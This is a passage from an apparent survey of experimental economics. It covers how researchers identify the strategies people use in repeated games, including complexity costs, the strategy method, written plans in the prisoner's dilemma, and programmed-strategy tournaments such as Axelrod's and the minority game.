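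A repeated game has too many strategies for a player to hold a belief about each, and several of them fit any given history. *A Generalized Approach to Belief Learning in Repeated Games* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) addressed the first problem by limiting players to a finite set of Moore machines. It compared learning models with and without repeated-game strategies in the prisoner's dilemma and three other two-player games. The models with these strategies came substantially closer to participants' behavior, and the rules they predicted overlapped with those that Ioannou and Romero inferred from the experimental data.

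This is evidence that people learn about something richer than single moves, but weaker evidence that they use those particular machines, since the models included no others. Andersen and de Peretti add that in a game with many players, the history contains only the combined result, so nobody can work out any one opponent's strategy. They restrict the set differently, by concentrating on strategies whose next choices are fixed whatever happens in between.

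### Does complexity put people off?

All these restrictions favor simple rules, so they leave out little that matters if people avoid complicated ones. Theorists have long explored that possibility. In a 1986 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, players first maximise their average payoff and then, among equally good machines, prefer the one with the fewest states. When two Grim players meet, neither uses the punishment state, so either could switch to Always Cooperate and earn the same with one state fewer, but the partner could then gain by defecting. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* studies how the set of equilibria changes as the penalty for each state rises.

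Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, tested whether people dislike extra states by having 275 people carry out 14 rules for typing letters in response to other letters, which appeared at random. Participants then chose between a trivial rule that paid $2 and a more elaborate one that paid a random amount between $2 and $6, by naming the lowest amount at which they would accept the elaborate rule. The excess over $2 measures how much they would give up to avoid it. Some of the rules have the same structure as strategies in the prisoner's dilemma.

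| Rule | States | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Type X until a B appears, then Y forever (like Grim) | 2 | $0.69 |
| Type X until a B appears, then Y until an A appears, then start over (like Tit-for-Tat) | 2 | $1.00 |
| Type X until B has appeared three times, then Y until an A appears, then start over | 4 | $1.23 |
| The Tit-for-Tat rule with the whole cycle written out twice | 4 | $1.79 |

On average, each extra state added about 24 cents to a rule's cost, and each extra arrow added about 12. A final state that the player never leaves, as in Grim, made a rule cheaper. The third rule cost less than its four states would imply, apparently because people counted the Bs. The last rule produces the same responses as the second, but people paid 79 cents more to avoid it. The cost of a rule therefore depends on its wording as well as the strategy it describes, which is a reason to word menus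 carefully. Among people who had made almost no mistakes at the start, repeating a rule ten times cut its cost by 48 cents, but by only about half as much if Oprea then changed the letters.

Oprea used these estimates to estimate the complexity of 18 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. The five simplest were Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Suspicious Tit-for-Tat. Together, they account for most of the estimated strategies in almost all the studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed. Oprea stresses that this comparison was made after the fact. The five strategies are also attractive for reasons other than simplicity, and they appear on most analysts' lists of strategies.

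Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, tested whether complexity affects cooperation by changing the prisoner's dilemma. In some versions, the action that counted as cooperating depended on the state of the game, making cooperative strategies more complex. Participants used these strategies less and simpler selfish ones more. Changing the game this way may affect more than the effort of remembering.

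Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, isolated the effect of having to keep track of past events in a task with no opponent. Participants chose repeatedly between two options. The first one they picked always paid 0.65. The other paid the same amount every time, which was equally likely to be 0, 0.65 or 1. The best plan is to try the second option immediately and go back if it pays nothing. This takes four states if the first pick is random, or three if the person always starts with the same option. When participants had to keep track of past events themselves, fewer than half behaved optimally in a typical task, and most used rules with fewer than four states. When the computer kept track for them, as many as 90% behaved optimally. A distracting second task doubled the time people took but did not systematically change their rules, so general difficulty does not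 explain the result.

*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) cites work by Guan and Oprea showing that people favor simple strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its own experiments suggest that complexity can also change the outcome people aim for, since bargaining games with more rounds led to more equal divisions.

People do use more complicated rules when simple ones perform badly enough. In the noisy games of Fudenberg and colleagues, a single error could lead two Tit-for-Tat players into a long cycle of punishment. Most participants used strategies more complex than Tit-for-Tat, while relatively few did in the same games without errors. A list of simple rules is therefore most likely to omit the strategies people use in games with errors.

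## Asking participants to write down a complete plan

With the strategy method, an experimenter can ask participants for their rules instead of guessing them. Participants say in advance what they would do in each situation, including those that rarely come up in ordinary play, and their answers determine their choices. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) illustrates this with a two-person game that Charness and Rabin ran. The first mover could take 550 points for each player or let the second mover choose between two other divisions. Only five of 66 first movers passed the decision on, so ordinary play would have yielded five decisions by second movers instead of the 66 obtained by asking all of them in advance.

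The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this method in 1967, using a game in which participants ran competing firms, setting prices and investing. In earlier experiments of this kind, researchers had asked participants to write down a reason for every choice, then sorted the reasons into categories, which gave only a coarse picture of how people decided. Selten's participants instead played the game until they understood it, then each drew up a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on. They presented their strategies as flow charts, which gave a response to anything that might happen without listing every way the game could unfold.

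Most later experiments use a simpler version in which participants only state a choice for each of several situations. Brandts and Charness consider Selten's original version better for studying in detail how people understand a game, what motivates them and what they expect. The simpler version takes less time, but in a repeated game the experimenter has to decide which situations to ask about.

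### How much freedom to give participants

The most restrictive format is a list of ready-made plans. *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies* (Cason and Mui, 2018) offered participants 20 plans for a prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 7/8, in which random errors sometimes reversed a player's choice. Some participants chose alone and others voted in groups. Always Defect was the most popular plan among both individuals and groups. Tit-for-2-Tats and a version of Grim that waits for two defections were also common. Groups chose Tit-for-Tat and forgiving strategies more often than individuals did, although individuals and groups cooperated at similar rates.

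A list of plans is easy to explain, and the researcher can just count the answers. It also lets people choose a complicated plan as easily as a simple one, which is useful in games with errors. But a list leaves out some plans and may suggest others. Cason and Mui's participants seldom tried different strategies in later supergames, perhaps because they had found a plan that suited them or had settled for the best one on the list.

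A less restrictive format asks participants what they would choose in each of a few set situations. In the experiment whose payoffs appear near the start of the report, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked five questions: what to choose in the first round, and what to choose after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Participants can express any of the 32 memory-one strategies this way, including Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, without seeing any of them suggested on the screen. They cannot express Tit-for-2-Tats or a plan to cooperate for three rounds and then stop.

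The most flexible format that inexperienced participants can manage in a laboratory session lets them choose which situations their plan distinguishes. In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Romero and Rosokha, 2017), participants built plans out of rules such as "if we both defected in the last round, defect". A rule could depend on any number of past rounds. Every plan needed a choice for the first round and a default for cases that no other rule covered. If several rules fit the recent history, the computer followed the one that covered the most rounds.

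| Strategy | First round | Default | Further rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate after both cooperated |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect after both defected; defect after you cooperated and the other defected |
| Tit-for-2-Tats | Cooperate | Cooperate | Four rules, each saying to defect after the other defected twice in a row |

Tit-for-2-Tats needs four further rules because each rule must also specify the player's own moves, which can combine in four ways over two rounds. Tit-for-3-Tats needs eight. Participants can therefore write lenient strategies in this format, but doing so is laborious.

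Rules that looked back one round or less determined about three quarters of the choices, but 65 of the 82 people whose plans Romero and Rosokha analysed used a rule that looked back three or more rounds at least once. An experiment with only the five questions would have missed these longer rules. Forty people at some point had a rule to defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation. Defecting in this way can reveal whether the other player will tolerate being exploited, which is useful to know in a game that lasts 20 rounds on average, but it can also end cooperation for good if the partner plays Grim. When Romero and Rosokha simulated games between the participants' plans, cooperation in the last four rounds of a supergame was 54%. It rose to 66% when they removed every rule that looked back more than one round.

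The most profitable plan in these simulations is unlikely to appear on a list of commonly studied strategies. It forgave a defection in the first round but punished later ones immediately, so it could establish steady cooperation with Suspicious Tit-for-Tat players, which neither Tit-for-Tat nor Grim can do. About 60% of the plans did not exactly match any of 20 commonly studied strategies, but most of those plans still behaved much like a familiar one. About three quarters of all plans fell into groups whose most typical member was Tit-for-Tat, Grim, Always Defect or Suspicious Tit-for-Tat.

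The main drawback is that some people do not understand the task. Romero and Rosokha gave 116 students a 20-question quiz and excluded from their analysis the 34 who did not do well enough, most of whom had answered fewer than 18 correctly. In their later experiment, where participants could also attach probabilities to their choices, 34 of 158 people failed an easier quiz. Almost half of those who failed had attended high school outside the United States, so Romero and Rosokha suspected that language was part of the problem. The results of such experiments therefore describe people who cope well with written rules.

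Freely built plans are also harder to analyse, because the effect of a rule depends on the rest of the plan. A plan whose only rule is "cooperate after both cooperated" always cooperates if its opening and default choices are to cooperate, and always defects if they are to defect. Romero and Rosokha therefore compared whole plans by running them against the same random sequences of opponents' moves and counting the rounds in which their choices differed.

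### Three phases to make the plans credible

People can write a plan without understanding the game, being able to express what they do, or caring whether the plan is right. Dal Bó and Fréchette divided each session into three phases to deal with these problems. Their main treatments involved 372 students. Of these, 246 gave their plan by answering five questions, and 126 could either do that or pick a plan from a menu. Another 74 people took part in extra sessions with longer games or a more flexible way of entering plans.

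In the first phase, participants played ordinary supergames with changing partners for about 20 minutes, choosing round by round, so they knew the game before anyone asked them for a plan. Because the experimenters fixed the time and not the number of supergames, participants played fewer when the continuation probability was higher. In the sessions with only the five questions, they played 24 to 46 supergames in this phase when the probability was 1/2, and 5 to 12 when it was 9/10.

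The second phase also lasted 20 minutes. Participants wrote a plan before the first supergame and could revise it before each later one, but they still made every choice themselves. After each supergame, the screen showed their own choices, the partner's choices, and the choices the plan would have produced in the same circumstances. If a participant had entered Grim but returned to cooperation when a partner did, the screen would show defection under the plan in rounds where the participant had cooperated, and the participant could then change the plan. This feedback helps people who know what they want to do but have trouble expressing it as a set of answers. Because participants still make their own choices, a researcher can also compare those choices with the choices of people who have not written plans.

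In the third phase, the computer played about 14 supergames using each person's last plan, and participants could not intervene or revise it. The points were worth as much as before, so a careless plan could cost them money. The computer took over when the 20 minutes ended, even in the middle of a supergame, and participants could not be sure which revision would be their last, so they had a reason to keep the plan up to date throughout the second phase.

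To avoid suggesting answers, Dal Bó and Fréchette also varied the order of the questions on the screen.

Some plans never use all of a participant's answers, so participants have no incentive to answer every question carefully. Of the 246 participants who had only the five questions, 17 submitted a plan that would defect in every round but answered "cooperate" for a situation that could never arise. They may have meant it or filled in the box without much thought. These answers would have mattered if the computer had sometimes reversed choices by mistake.

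### What people wrote

The table gives the last plan each of these 246 participants submitted before the computer took over. R is the number of points each player earns when both cooperate.

| Continuation probability | R | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-Tat | Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 58% | 6% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 32% | 36% | 13% | 5% | 14% |
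| 3/4 | 32 | 41% | 5% | 11% | 18% | 25% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 9% | 39% | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| 9/10 | 32 | 14% | 12% | 42% | 10% | 22% |

Always Defect, Grim and Tit-for-Tat made up 72% of the submitted plans, compared with about 9% if participants had picked among the 32 possible plans at random. But 21 of the 32 plans appeared at least once, so participants did use the range of options the questions gave them.

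Always Defect becomes less common as games get longer and as the payoff from joint cooperation (R) rises. Among people who chose either Grim or Tit-for-Tat, the share choosing Tit-for-Tat rises as games get longer. With R = 48, 7 of 27 chose Tit-for-Tat at a continuation probability of 1/2, and 15 of 33 did at 3/4. With R = 32, 3 of 6 chose it at 1/2, 5 of 7 at 3/4 and 21 of 27 at 9/10.

The payoffs suggest a reason. Grim and Tit-for-Tat earn the same against a partner who plays Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Grim or Tit-for-Tat, but different amounts against Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first. A Tit-for-Tat player and this partner take turns defecting, so the Tit-for-Tat player's payoff alternates between 12 and 50 points. A Grim player also earns 12 and then 50, but after that both players defect and earn 25 each round. At a continuation probability of 1/2, either strategy earns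 about 49 points per supergame on average, because few games last long enough for the difference to matter. At 9/10, Tit-for-Tat earns 300 points and Grim about 260. Permanent punishment therefore lowers earnings mainly in long games. The plans do not show whether participants reasoned this way.

Of the 126 participants who had a menu, 30 chose to answer the five questions instead, and the others picked a ready-made plan. The menu included Tit-for-2-Tats, versions of Grim that wait for several defections, and plans that punish for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. Even so, 115 of the 126 final choices (91%) were plans that the five questions could have expressed. The other 11 needed a longer memory or a count of rounds. In games without errors, limiting people to memory-one plans therefore seems to exclude few of the complete strategies they would pick.

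People may still look back more than one round. A menu offers whole plans and does not let people add exceptions, so a participant who wanted to play Grim but also test the partner with a defection after ten rounds of mutual cooperation could not have entered that plan in these menu sessions or through the five questions. Many of Romero and Rosokha's participants wrote exceptions of this kind, though their games were also longer.

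The format also seems to affect which simple strategy people choose. The next table compares sessions that offered only the five questions with sessions that also offered the menu. For the menu sessions, it counts both the strategies participants picked from the menu and those they built.

| Continuation probability | R | Always Defect: questions / menu | Grim: questions / menu | Tit-for-Tat: questions / menu |
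|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 32% / 15% | 36% / 50% | 13% / 29% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 41% / 46% | 5% / 29% | 11% / 7% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 9% / 23% | 39% / 33% | 33% / 23% |
| 9/10 | 32 | 14% / 18% | 12% / 21% | 42% / 24% |

Grim was more common with the menu in three of the four games, possibly because the menu describes it whole, while people answering the five questions have to build it one answer at a time. But some of the gaps may be chance, because each game with a menu was run in only two sessions, with different people from those who had only the questions, and participants in the same session influence one another. The move towards Tit-for-Tat in longer games appears in the menu sessions too, but more weakly. Among people who chose Grim or Tit-for-Tat with R = 32, 2 of 10 preferred Tit-for-Tat at 3/4 and 8 of 15 did at 9/10. With R = 48, the share preferring Tit-for-Tat hardly changed between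 1/2 and 3/4.

### Does writing a plan change how people play?

Asking participants what they would do "if I last selected 1 and the other selected 2" suggests to them that their choice might depend on what happened in the last round, which some of them might never have considered. If writing a plan teaches people to play differently, the plans describe behavior that the experiment created.

Comparing the first phase with the second cannot settle this, because participants also gain experience. At a continuation probability of 9/10, first-round cooperation rose from 42% in the first phase to 62% in the second. At a probability of 1/2 with R = 32, where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, it fell from 12% to 9%. Participants may have been learning which behavior earns more in each game.

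Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore added data from an earlier experiment of theirs, in which people played the same games without writing plans. For each of the four games, they estimated the effect of asking for plans on cooperation overall, in the first round, and in the second round after each of the four possible first-round outcomes. Two of the 24 estimates were statistically significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. People who wrote plans cooperated 4 percentage points more in first rounds when the continuation probability was 1/2 and R was 32, and 4 points less after mutual cooperation when the continuation probability was 3/4 and R was 48.

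The estimates rule out a large effect in only some games. Where R is 48, the standard errors for overall cooperation are about 6 points, so the comparison could have missed a true effect of 10 points. The estimates for cooperation after a partner's first defection are even less precise. They range from 18 points less cooperation to 8 points more, and none differs reliably from zero. The comparison covers only continuation probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4, so it cannot explain the large rise in cooperation at 9/10.

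Dal Bó and Fréchette found more signs of an effect when they used only the data from the later experiment. All four estimates for overall cooperation were positive, between 3 and 10 points, and the one for the game with probability 3/4 and R = 32 was significant at the 5% level. But in this experiment, all the play without plans came before participants started writing plans, so greater experience may explain the difference.

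Romero and Rosokha tested the effect of writing rules in longer games by varying when people started to write them. Everyone played ten supergames in the ordinary way. In the next ten, 44 people built rules while 38 continued as before. The rule builders cooperated in 61% of rounds and the others in 66%, a difference that chance could easily produce. With groups this small, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Cooperation declined within supergames in both groups, so the decline that Romero and Rosokha trace to rules for ending long cooperation also occurred among people who had not yet written any rules.

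After watching the computer play 30 supergames with their rules, 26 of the rule builders in Romero and Rosokha's experiment went back to choosing for themselves. Cooperation then rose to 76%, from 56% in the last 20 supergames that the computer played. Romero and Rosokha suggest that people may have kept learning while they watched. The rules may also never have fully captured what people wanted to do. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because participants could not update their rules during those 30 supergames.

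### Calm plans and heated decisions

All these comparisons look at the choices people make after being asked for a plan. They show little sign that the request changes how people play, but a plan can still differ from behavior because people write it calmly. Someone who has just lost 20 points to a partner's defection may punish more harshly than they would have predicted. Researchers call decisions made in the moment "hot" and decisions planned in advance "cold". The difference matters a lot for identifying strategies, because Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Tit-for-2-Tats differ only in how they respond to defections.

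Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons between the strategy method and ordinary play, across many kinds of games. Sixteen found no difference, nine had mixed results and four found a difference. These results are encouraging for the strategy method, but some comparisons may have found no difference because they had too few participants. In one of the mixed cases, 8 of 19 second movers cooperated in ordinary play, compared with 5 of 19 under the strategy method.

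All five studies in the survey that allowed a comparison found less punishment with the strategy method. If the method made no difference, the chance of all five finding less would be one in 32.

| Situation | Ordinary play | Strategy method |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing an unfavorable choice that followed a deceptive message | 56% | 28% |
| Punishing an unfavorable choice that followed an honest message | 27% | 12% |
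| Punishing a selfish choice when punishment is cheap | 42% | 0% |
| Rejecting an unequal division of money, at a cost to oneself | 44% | 30% |

Another of the five studies used prisoner's dilemmas in which people could pay to reduce others' earnings afterwards. Cooperators punished defectors nearly twice as much in ordinary play as they did when writing down plans. If the same holds in repeated games, written plans would make people look more lenient than they are.

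Two other patterns in the survey suggest that the problem may be smaller in repeated games. All four studies that found a clear difference asked participants for at most two conditional choices, and none of the 16 studies that asked for more found one. The difference also appeared in three of the 15 comparisons where people played once, but in only one of the 14 where they played several times. Brandts and Charness are cautious about both patterns because the studies differ in many other ways.

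The survey also includes a repeated game between sellers who compete on price. When sellers faced a new competitor each round, it made little difference whether the second seller replied to an actual price or stated a reply to every possible price in advance. When the same two sellers met throughout, average prices were about 23% lower if the second seller replied to an actual price. Lower prices mean less cooperation between the sellers, so people cooperated more when they planned their replies. This game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma more closely than most in the survey, which is a reason for caution about levels of cooperation in elicited plans.

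Differences between treatments seem to depend less on the method used than the levels measured in each treatment do. In the experiment with deceptive messages, deception roughly doubled the rate of punishment under both the strategy method and ordinary play. Brandts and Charness knew of no case in which an effect found with the strategy method was missing in ordinary play. On that evidence, the finding that Tit-for-Tat becomes more common relative to Grim in longer games is more reliable than the exact share of people who chose either strategy.

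Plans made calmly can be harsher than actual play. Offerman and colleagues ran a game in which each generation of players decides whether to cooperate with the next, and had participants both make that decision and write down a strategy. When the experimenters recommended a Grim strategy, 8 of 30 choices contradicted the participant's own plan, compared with 3 of 31 without the recommendation. Typically, the participant had adopted Grim but cooperated when it required defection. These people planned more punishment than they were willing to carry out, probably because the experimenters had recommended it. Including Grim in a menu of strategies is not a recommendation, but it might have a similar, milder effect.

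*Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, a later paper by Chen and Schonger, gives a theoretical reason to expect the strategy method and ordinary play to produce different behavior. Game theory treats a plan made in advance as equivalent to a series of choices made as the game unfolds, but this holds only if a decision about one situation does not change how people feel about the outcome in another. Suppose someone takes satisfaction in having resolved to punish cheats. With the strategy method, they can enjoy that satisfaction without having to punish anyone if their partner turns out to be honest. In ordinary play with an honest partner, they never have to decide whether to punish. Chen and Schonger found that this kind of bias can be substantial.

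Dal Bó and Fréchette's second phase reduces the problem because participants wrote and revised their plans between real games and saw where their plans differed from their choices. Checking whether the final plans match people's own choices still requires comparing the two person by person.

### Are people drawn to simple or safe plans?

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, raise two further objections. First, people may choose simple plans because their earnings are easier to work out. Second, using one plan for many supergames changes the risk. In a single supergame, a person who cooperates in the first round may meet a defector and earn 12 points, and someone who dislikes risk may defect to avoid this. A plan that plays 14 supergames will meet a mixture of partners, so good and bad luck tend to balance out, and the same person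 may be willing to let it cooperate. Backhaus and Breitmoser call this hedging. They add that nobody can currently measure how much it distorts plans, because the effect depends on what each person believes about the others' plans.

The objection about risk applies mainly to people who judge each supergame separately. Someone who thinks about their total earnings can also balance good and bad luck in ordinary play, by behaving the same way in every supergame. Experimenters could reduce the problem by using each plan in only one supergame, but a careless plan would then reduce earnings less, and one supergame is little evidence of how well a plan works.

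Whether people seem to prefer simple plans depends on how they enter them. In the menu sessions, choosing Tit-for-2-Tats took no more work than choosing Tit-for-Tat, yet few people chose a plan that needed more than memory-one rules. The effort of entering a plan therefore cannot explain their preference for simple ones, although the effort of thinking about plans might. Romero and Rosokha's participants had to do extra work to add each rule covering more than one round, and most of them added such rules. By the time the computer took over, the average plan contained 2.6 one-round rules and 6.4 longer ones, plus its opening and default choices.

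## Experiments in which participants submit, test and revise strategies

Participants in a multi-round strategy experiment have weeks to learn the game, express what they want to do and correct their mistakes, whereas people who write a plan in a laboratory session have an hour or two. Each participant programs a strategy, a computer plays all the programs against one another, and everyone sees the results before handing in a new version in the next submission round.

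### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known strategy tournaments relied on volunteers and aimed to find good strategies, not typical ones. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Tit-for-Tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per game, while two players who always cooperated would each have scored 600. Axelrod gave the results and his analysis to the entrants of a second tournament, which was also open to readers of computer magazines. This time 63 programs competed, the players did not know how long the games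 would last, and Tit-for-Tat won again.

Later work has made Tit-for-Tat's victory look less decisive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the second tournament to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. The results varied because some programs make random choices. Tit-for-Tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly plays Tit-for-Tat, but every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems to be choosing at random or defecting most of the time, and starts defecting if so. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original entrants had been especially favorable opponents for Tit-for-Tat.

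A program's ranking also depended on the tournament's format and scoring. Using the scores from the first tournament, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-Tat won in 11% of the 756,756 possible divisions, while the program that had originally come second won in 30%. If programs had been ranked by the number of opponents they beat, Tit-for-Tat would have come last, because it can never outscore its opponent. Judging from the descriptions of the programs, Rapoport and colleagues think most entrants were trying to beat each opponent, although Axelrod had told them to collect as many points as possible. A submitted strategy therefore reflects what the entrant thought the contest rewarded as well as how the entrant would play.

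A program may also fail to do what its author intended. Knight and colleagues found an error in the surviving code of the program that came second in 1980. The error made the program's behavior in one game depend on what had happened in earlier games. The program came twelfth when they corrected the error, but they could not tell whether it had affected the original result. Later experiments gave participants tools for checking their programs.

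### Programming a firm

Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich (1997), in *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players*, used the tournament to study how people approach a game. The experiment took place in a 1987 seminar for 24 economics students in Bonn. In each of 20 rounds, two firms chose how much to produce, and the price was 300 minus their total output. One firm had high fixed costs and low costs per unit, and the other the reverse, so there was no obvious fair division of the market. If each firm maximises its profit in a single round, given the other's output, they produce 111 and 69 units and earn 2,501 and 3,501. If they cut production to about 87 and 50 units, they earn about 3,615 and 4,314, but either firm could then earn more in that round by producing more.

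The students first played the game against changing anonymous opponents in three sessions a week apart. They then wrote programs for both firms, which could use the whole history of the game, and competed in three tournaments. They could test their programs by playing against them. Between tournaments, they received printouts of their programs' games and discussed strategic problems. For the last tournament, they also had to explain the reasons for their decisions.

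Most of the final programs did not predict what the other firm would do and did not maximise anything. The participants who wrote them had chosen a pair of outputs that they considered fair, which Selten and colleagues call an ideal point. A typical program began with one to four rounds of preset outputs. It then followed what Selten and colleagues call a "measure-for-measure policy", moving its output towards the ideal point when the other firm did so and away from it when the other firm moved away. It stopped cooperating in the last one to four rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, where joint cooperation is the only reasonable ideal point, measure-for-measure is Tit-for-Tat. Mitzkewitz (2018), in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*, sees the programs as evidence that fairness standards and rules of thumb drive behavior in this game.

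Selten and colleagues identified 13 characteristics, each present in most of the final programs to which it applied. Programs with more of these characteristics earned more, and each characteristic was individually associated with higher earnings. This does not show that the typical approach would do well elsewhere, because the programs played only against one another. A program that signals cooperation in the usual way may do well mainly because the others respond to that signal. The students had also influenced one another for a whole semester, and Selten and colleagues accept that another group might have developed a different approach and that one experiment is not enough for far-reaching conclusions. An earlier study by Fader and Hauser, in which participants programmed firms that competed on price, found no typical structure. This may be because its participants submitted only one program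 for each version of the game and had not played it beforehand.

### A program for every 3×3 game

In *How to Play 3x3-Games* (Selten, Abbink and colleagues, 2000), 36 students each wrote a rule for playing any one-off game in which two players each have three choices. The 18 payoffs in each game were random whole numbers from 0 to 99. The students were in two groups that had no contact with each other. They drew their rules as flow charts, which one of the researchers translated into code. Each group held five tournaments over the same 500,000 games. After each of the first four, students could study how their program had done in 1,000 of the games. The programs could not remember earlier games, so any improvement came from the students' revisions.

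The share of games in which the two programs reached a pure equilibrium rose from 51% in the first tournament to 74% in the last. Selten and colleagues describe these as percentages of the games that have a pure equilibrium, but their other figures are consistent only with percentages of all games. About a fifth of the games have no pure equilibrium, so the highest possible share was about 80%. In games with exactly one pure equilibrium, the programs reached it 98% of the time in the last tournament. In games with several, they tended to choose the one with the highest total payoff.

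The students did not look for mixed equilibria in the games without a pure one. Many started from the choice with the highest average payoff, which is the best reply to someone who picks at random. Others used the best reply to a player who reasons that way, or the best reply to that reply. They rarely went further, possibly because the choice with the highest average payoff earns more than either of the more elaborate rules against a player who has taken all of these steps.

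The steady improvement in both independent groups is striking, though there were only two. Students had a clear target in games with one pure equilibrium, because the equilibrium stays the same however other students revise their programs. Their grades also depended partly on how close their program came to the highest possible payoff, and they gained nothing by ranking above other students. The minority game has no fixed target, because a good rule does badly if enough people adopt it.

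### Five weeks of the minority game

*Strategies and evolution in the minority game* (Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2014) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind on the minority game. The experiment, also described in Linde's thesis, took place in April 2009 with students from a demanding bachelor's program at the University of Amsterdam that combines natural and social sciences. In a first laboratory session, the students played two ten-round games, each in a different group of five. They then learned how to write strategies, showed they understood by programming two rules the researchers described in words, and submitted their first strategy. Four more submission rounds followed, one a week.

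A strategy was a list of if-then rules, each giving a probability of switching to the other color. For example, a participant could write that if they had lost in a group of four in the last round, they would switch with probability 0.6. The computer used the first rule whose condition was true, and did not switch if no condition was true. Conditions could refer to the number of players on the strategy's own side, from one to five, and whether it had switched, in each of the last five rounds. There were therefore ten possibilities per round and 10⁵ = 100,000 possible histories. Participants could not refer to red or blue, since the colors make no difference in the game.

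Between submission rounds, participants could test as many strategies as they liked on a website. Each test was a game of 100 rounds against four strategies drawn at random from the previous week's submissions. In the first week, the opponents were simple programs that switched with a fixed probability. The screen displayed the other players' choices in an order that made it almost impossible to work out their individual strategies. On average, participants tried eight strategies and ran about 150 simulations per submission round.

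The computer then played every possible group of five submitted strategies for 100 rounds. The 42 strategies in the first submission round made 850,668 groups. Each strategy's rank depended on its average points over all its games. The top five earned €75, €60, €45, €30 and €15, and double these amounts in the last submission round. Everyone who submitted a strategy and completed a short questionnaire received €5, which they could give up for the chance of a bigger prize.

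### What people submitted

Participants submitted 180 strategies over the five weeks, of which 110 were unique, because some people resubmitted a strategy and some had the same idea as someone else. More than 90% of the strategies used information from the previous round, about two thirds from two rounds back and about half from three rounds back. At most 17% used information from four rounds back, and 13% from five. The five-round limit therefore probably excluded little, although people might have used longer histories if they had been available on the screen. About 75% of the strategies switched with a probability between 0 and 1 in some situations.

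To compare strategies, Linde calculated each one's probability of switching after each of the 100,000 histories. The distance between two strategies is the average difference between these probabilities, with more weight on histories that would be more common if everyone chose at random. For example, the distance between "never switch" and "always switch with probability 0.5" is 0.5, because they differ by that amount after every history. "Switch with probability 0.5 only after a loss" differs from "never switch" only after losses, and from "always switch with probability 0.5" only after wins. Random players lose 68.75% of the time, so its distances from the two strategies are 0.34 and 0.16, respectively.

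Linde then grouped the strategies by distance, leaving out three very long ones that a participant had generated by computer. The table shows the six clusters and the most central strategy in each, which is the one closest on average to the others in the cluster. The last two columns give the average points per 100 rounds in games with strategies from all clusters and in games with strategies from the same cluster only.

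| Most central strategy | Strategies in cluster | Average rate of switching | Points, all clusters | Points, same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with probability 0.8 after a loss and 0.5 after three wins in a row | 14 | 54% | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Always switch with probability 0.9 | 16 | 71% | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| Always switch with probability 0.5 | 33 | 45% | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Switch only after a win | 13 | 46% | 30.8 | 23.9 |
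| Never switch | 18 | 17% | 34.5 | 36.6 |
| Switch with probability 0.5 after a loss | 13 | 34% | 32.6 | 32.4 |

The central strategies are only rough descriptions of their clusters. The "never switch" cluster includes a strategy that switches after four losses in a row. That strategy won a prize in all three submission rounds it entered. Most prize-winning strategies came from this cluster, and the most successful ones were reluctant to switch but did so after repeated losses.

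As in the route-choice experiment, a strategy of switching only after a win does better when other players switch after a loss. A strategy of this kind won the last submission round, but it does very badly against copies of itself. If three of five such players choose red and two choose blue, the two winners switch to red, all five then lose, and nobody switches again.

### Why average results hide the rules

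Average scores were close to 31.25 points, and the share of rounds split three against two was close to 62.5%, the values expected when everyone chooses at random.

| Submission round | Strategies | Average points | Lowest score | Highest score | Rounds split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 31.69 | 29.31 | 34.68 | 63.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 31.12 | 21.65 | 41.65 | 61.7% |
| 3 | 34 | 31.88 | 24.98 | 36.96 | 64.6% |
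| 4 | 36 | 32.29 | 28.00 | 39.87 | 66.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31.85 | 18.93 | 43.06 | 64.3% |

The participants were not all randomising with probability 1/2, although the averages alone could easily give that impression. If they had been, every strategy would have had the same expected score. Scores ranged from 19 to 43 points, and luck cannot explain that range because each strategy played more than 30,000 games. When Linde ran all the games a second time, the rankings were almost identical.

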